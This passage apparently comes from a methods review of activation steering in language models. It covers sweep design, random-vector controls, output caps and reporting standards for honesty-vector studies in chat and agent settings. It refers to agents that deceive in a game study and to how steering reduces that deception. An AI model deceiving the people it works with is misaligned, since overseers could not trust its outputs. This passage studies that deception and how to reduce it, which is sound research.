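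Raw units can also create false patterns. Across seven results, Pinto found a correlation of 0.89 between one feature of the curves and the disagreement between two estimates of the shift between chat and agent, and thought the feature explained the disagreement. The correlation fell to 0.32 when Pinto expressed each disagreement as a fraction of the estimate, because it had mostly reflected the different sizes of the models' units.

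Ratios within one model avoid this problem because the units cancel. Gemma-3-12B's half-effect dose was 2,320 in chat and 1,434 in the agent, a difference of 886, while the difference for Qwen2.5-7B was only 12.4. Yet in both models, the agent dose was about 62% of the chat dose.

A steering vector's size relative to the activation can still change within one model. In the five results where Pinto compared activation lengths, activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent than in chat, so the same added vector was 10% to 16% larger relative to the activation.

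### What a sweep needs

Pinto set these conditions for measuring a half-effect dose:

- The sweep has at least five coefficients, in both chat and the agent. The largest is at least four times the smallest, and the half-effect dose lies between them.
- At least five matched random vectors serve as controls.
- The half-effect dose is below a ceiling, above which Pinto doesn't trust the reading.

The fitted S-shaped curve has four adjustable parameters, so it can often pass exactly through four points even if it is the wrong shape. A fifth coefficient is needed to reveal a poor fit. Of 25 pairs of chat and agent sweeps in Pinto's earlier data, only one met the first condition.

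Steering with random vectors shows how much any vector of the same size would change the output. A single random vector can mislead, because random directions have different effects. *VERS* tested three on easy arithmetic questions. They lengthened answers by 0% to 19%, and their effect on expressions of doubt ranged from an 18% reduction to a 25% increase. Even with five random vectors, a steering vector that is no better than a random one has a one-in-six chance of beating them all. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 random vectors.

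To find the ceiling, Pinto measures the difference between chat and agent responses at each coefficient, with the real vector and with the random vectors. The difference under the real vector peaks and then shrinks as the coefficient rises. The ceiling is the first coefficient after the peak where this difference is no larger than the difference under the random vectors. Two of eight results failed this test, and Pinto excluded them from the conclusions.

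A study's code may not apply all of its written conditions. Pinto planned to drop any model on which steering changed chat responses by less than 25 points or failed to beat the random vectors, but the code checked only the first condition. Applying the second afterwards would remove one result, which does not show a clear shift.

A starred α also has three meanings in these works: the collapse point in Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the trust ceiling in Pinto, and the chosen coefficient in Zhao and colleagues.

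### What the honesty studies report

The two most detailed studies of honesty vectors compare as follows:

| Item | Herbster and colleagues | Casey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 26 of 80 on Llama, 32 of 64 on Qwen, after a search of all layers | 32 of 64 on Qwen, from the earlier study |
| Token positions | All tokens and generated tokens only | Not in the main text |
| Unit of α | Class gaps, standard deviations or reflections, depending on the rule | Standard deviations |
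| Coefficients tested | Five to seven per rule | 0, 12, 24 and 36 |
| Random control | None in the main comparisons | None |
| Cache handling | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |
| Output cap | 1,024 tokens per reply | 300 characters of private thoughts |
| Episode length | Five turns for honesty, ten for compassion | Six to seven model calls per live game, 40 turns in replays |

The sweeps by Herbster and colleagues are wide enough to meet the first part of Pinto's conditions, at least in chat. But five of the six all-token honesty settings they selected, including the fixed-rule setting on Qwen, are at the top of the tested range, so the sweeps may have stopped too early. They used the same ranges for every trait, which saves work but makes stopping too early more likely.

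Casey and colleagues tested too few coefficients, and the largest gap in their evidence is between α = 24 and α = 36. Over that range, deception became rare, but repetition in the uncapped replays rose about tenfold. Testing a few coefficients in between could show whether the agent can become almost fully honest before it starts to loop.

The fixed rule on Qwen moves every prompt token by about five class gaps. A shift that large in any direction might weaken a dishonest system prompt, so part of the gain in honesty could come from disrupting that instruction. There are no random controls to rule this out, but matched random vectors at the same settings would test it directly.

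Output caps can hide how bad a setting is. In the compassion tests on Llama, the average reply under the fixed rule grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at α = 4 and above. The cap was 1,024 tokens, so many of those replies must have reached it, and the average doesn't show how long they would have been without it. Reply length stayed stable under honesty steering, but the cap on private thoughts in Four Bridges probably hid loops. Studies should therefore report the share of replies that reach the cap.

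Cache handling matters mainly when an operator steers only generated tokens or changes the coefficient partway through an episode.

Other honesty-related tests offer less guidance on how strongly to steer. Wang, Zhang and Sun published no measurements from their search, and Nguyen and colleagues tried only three coefficients.

An agent study would be easier to compare and repeat if it published these details:

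- the layer, the token positions and the exact steering formula
- the vector's length, the class means and the average activation length at that layer
- results for every coefficient, including those that failed
- results for matched random vectors
- cache handling, output caps and the share of replies that reached them
- honesty, coherence and task success at several points in the episode.

A full sweep would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. With 80 episodes per setting, testing the honesty vector and five random vectors at five coefficients takes 2,480 episodes, including 80 without steering. Running the random vectors only at the chosen coefficient would reduce the total to 880, but the operator could not calculate Pinto's ceiling.
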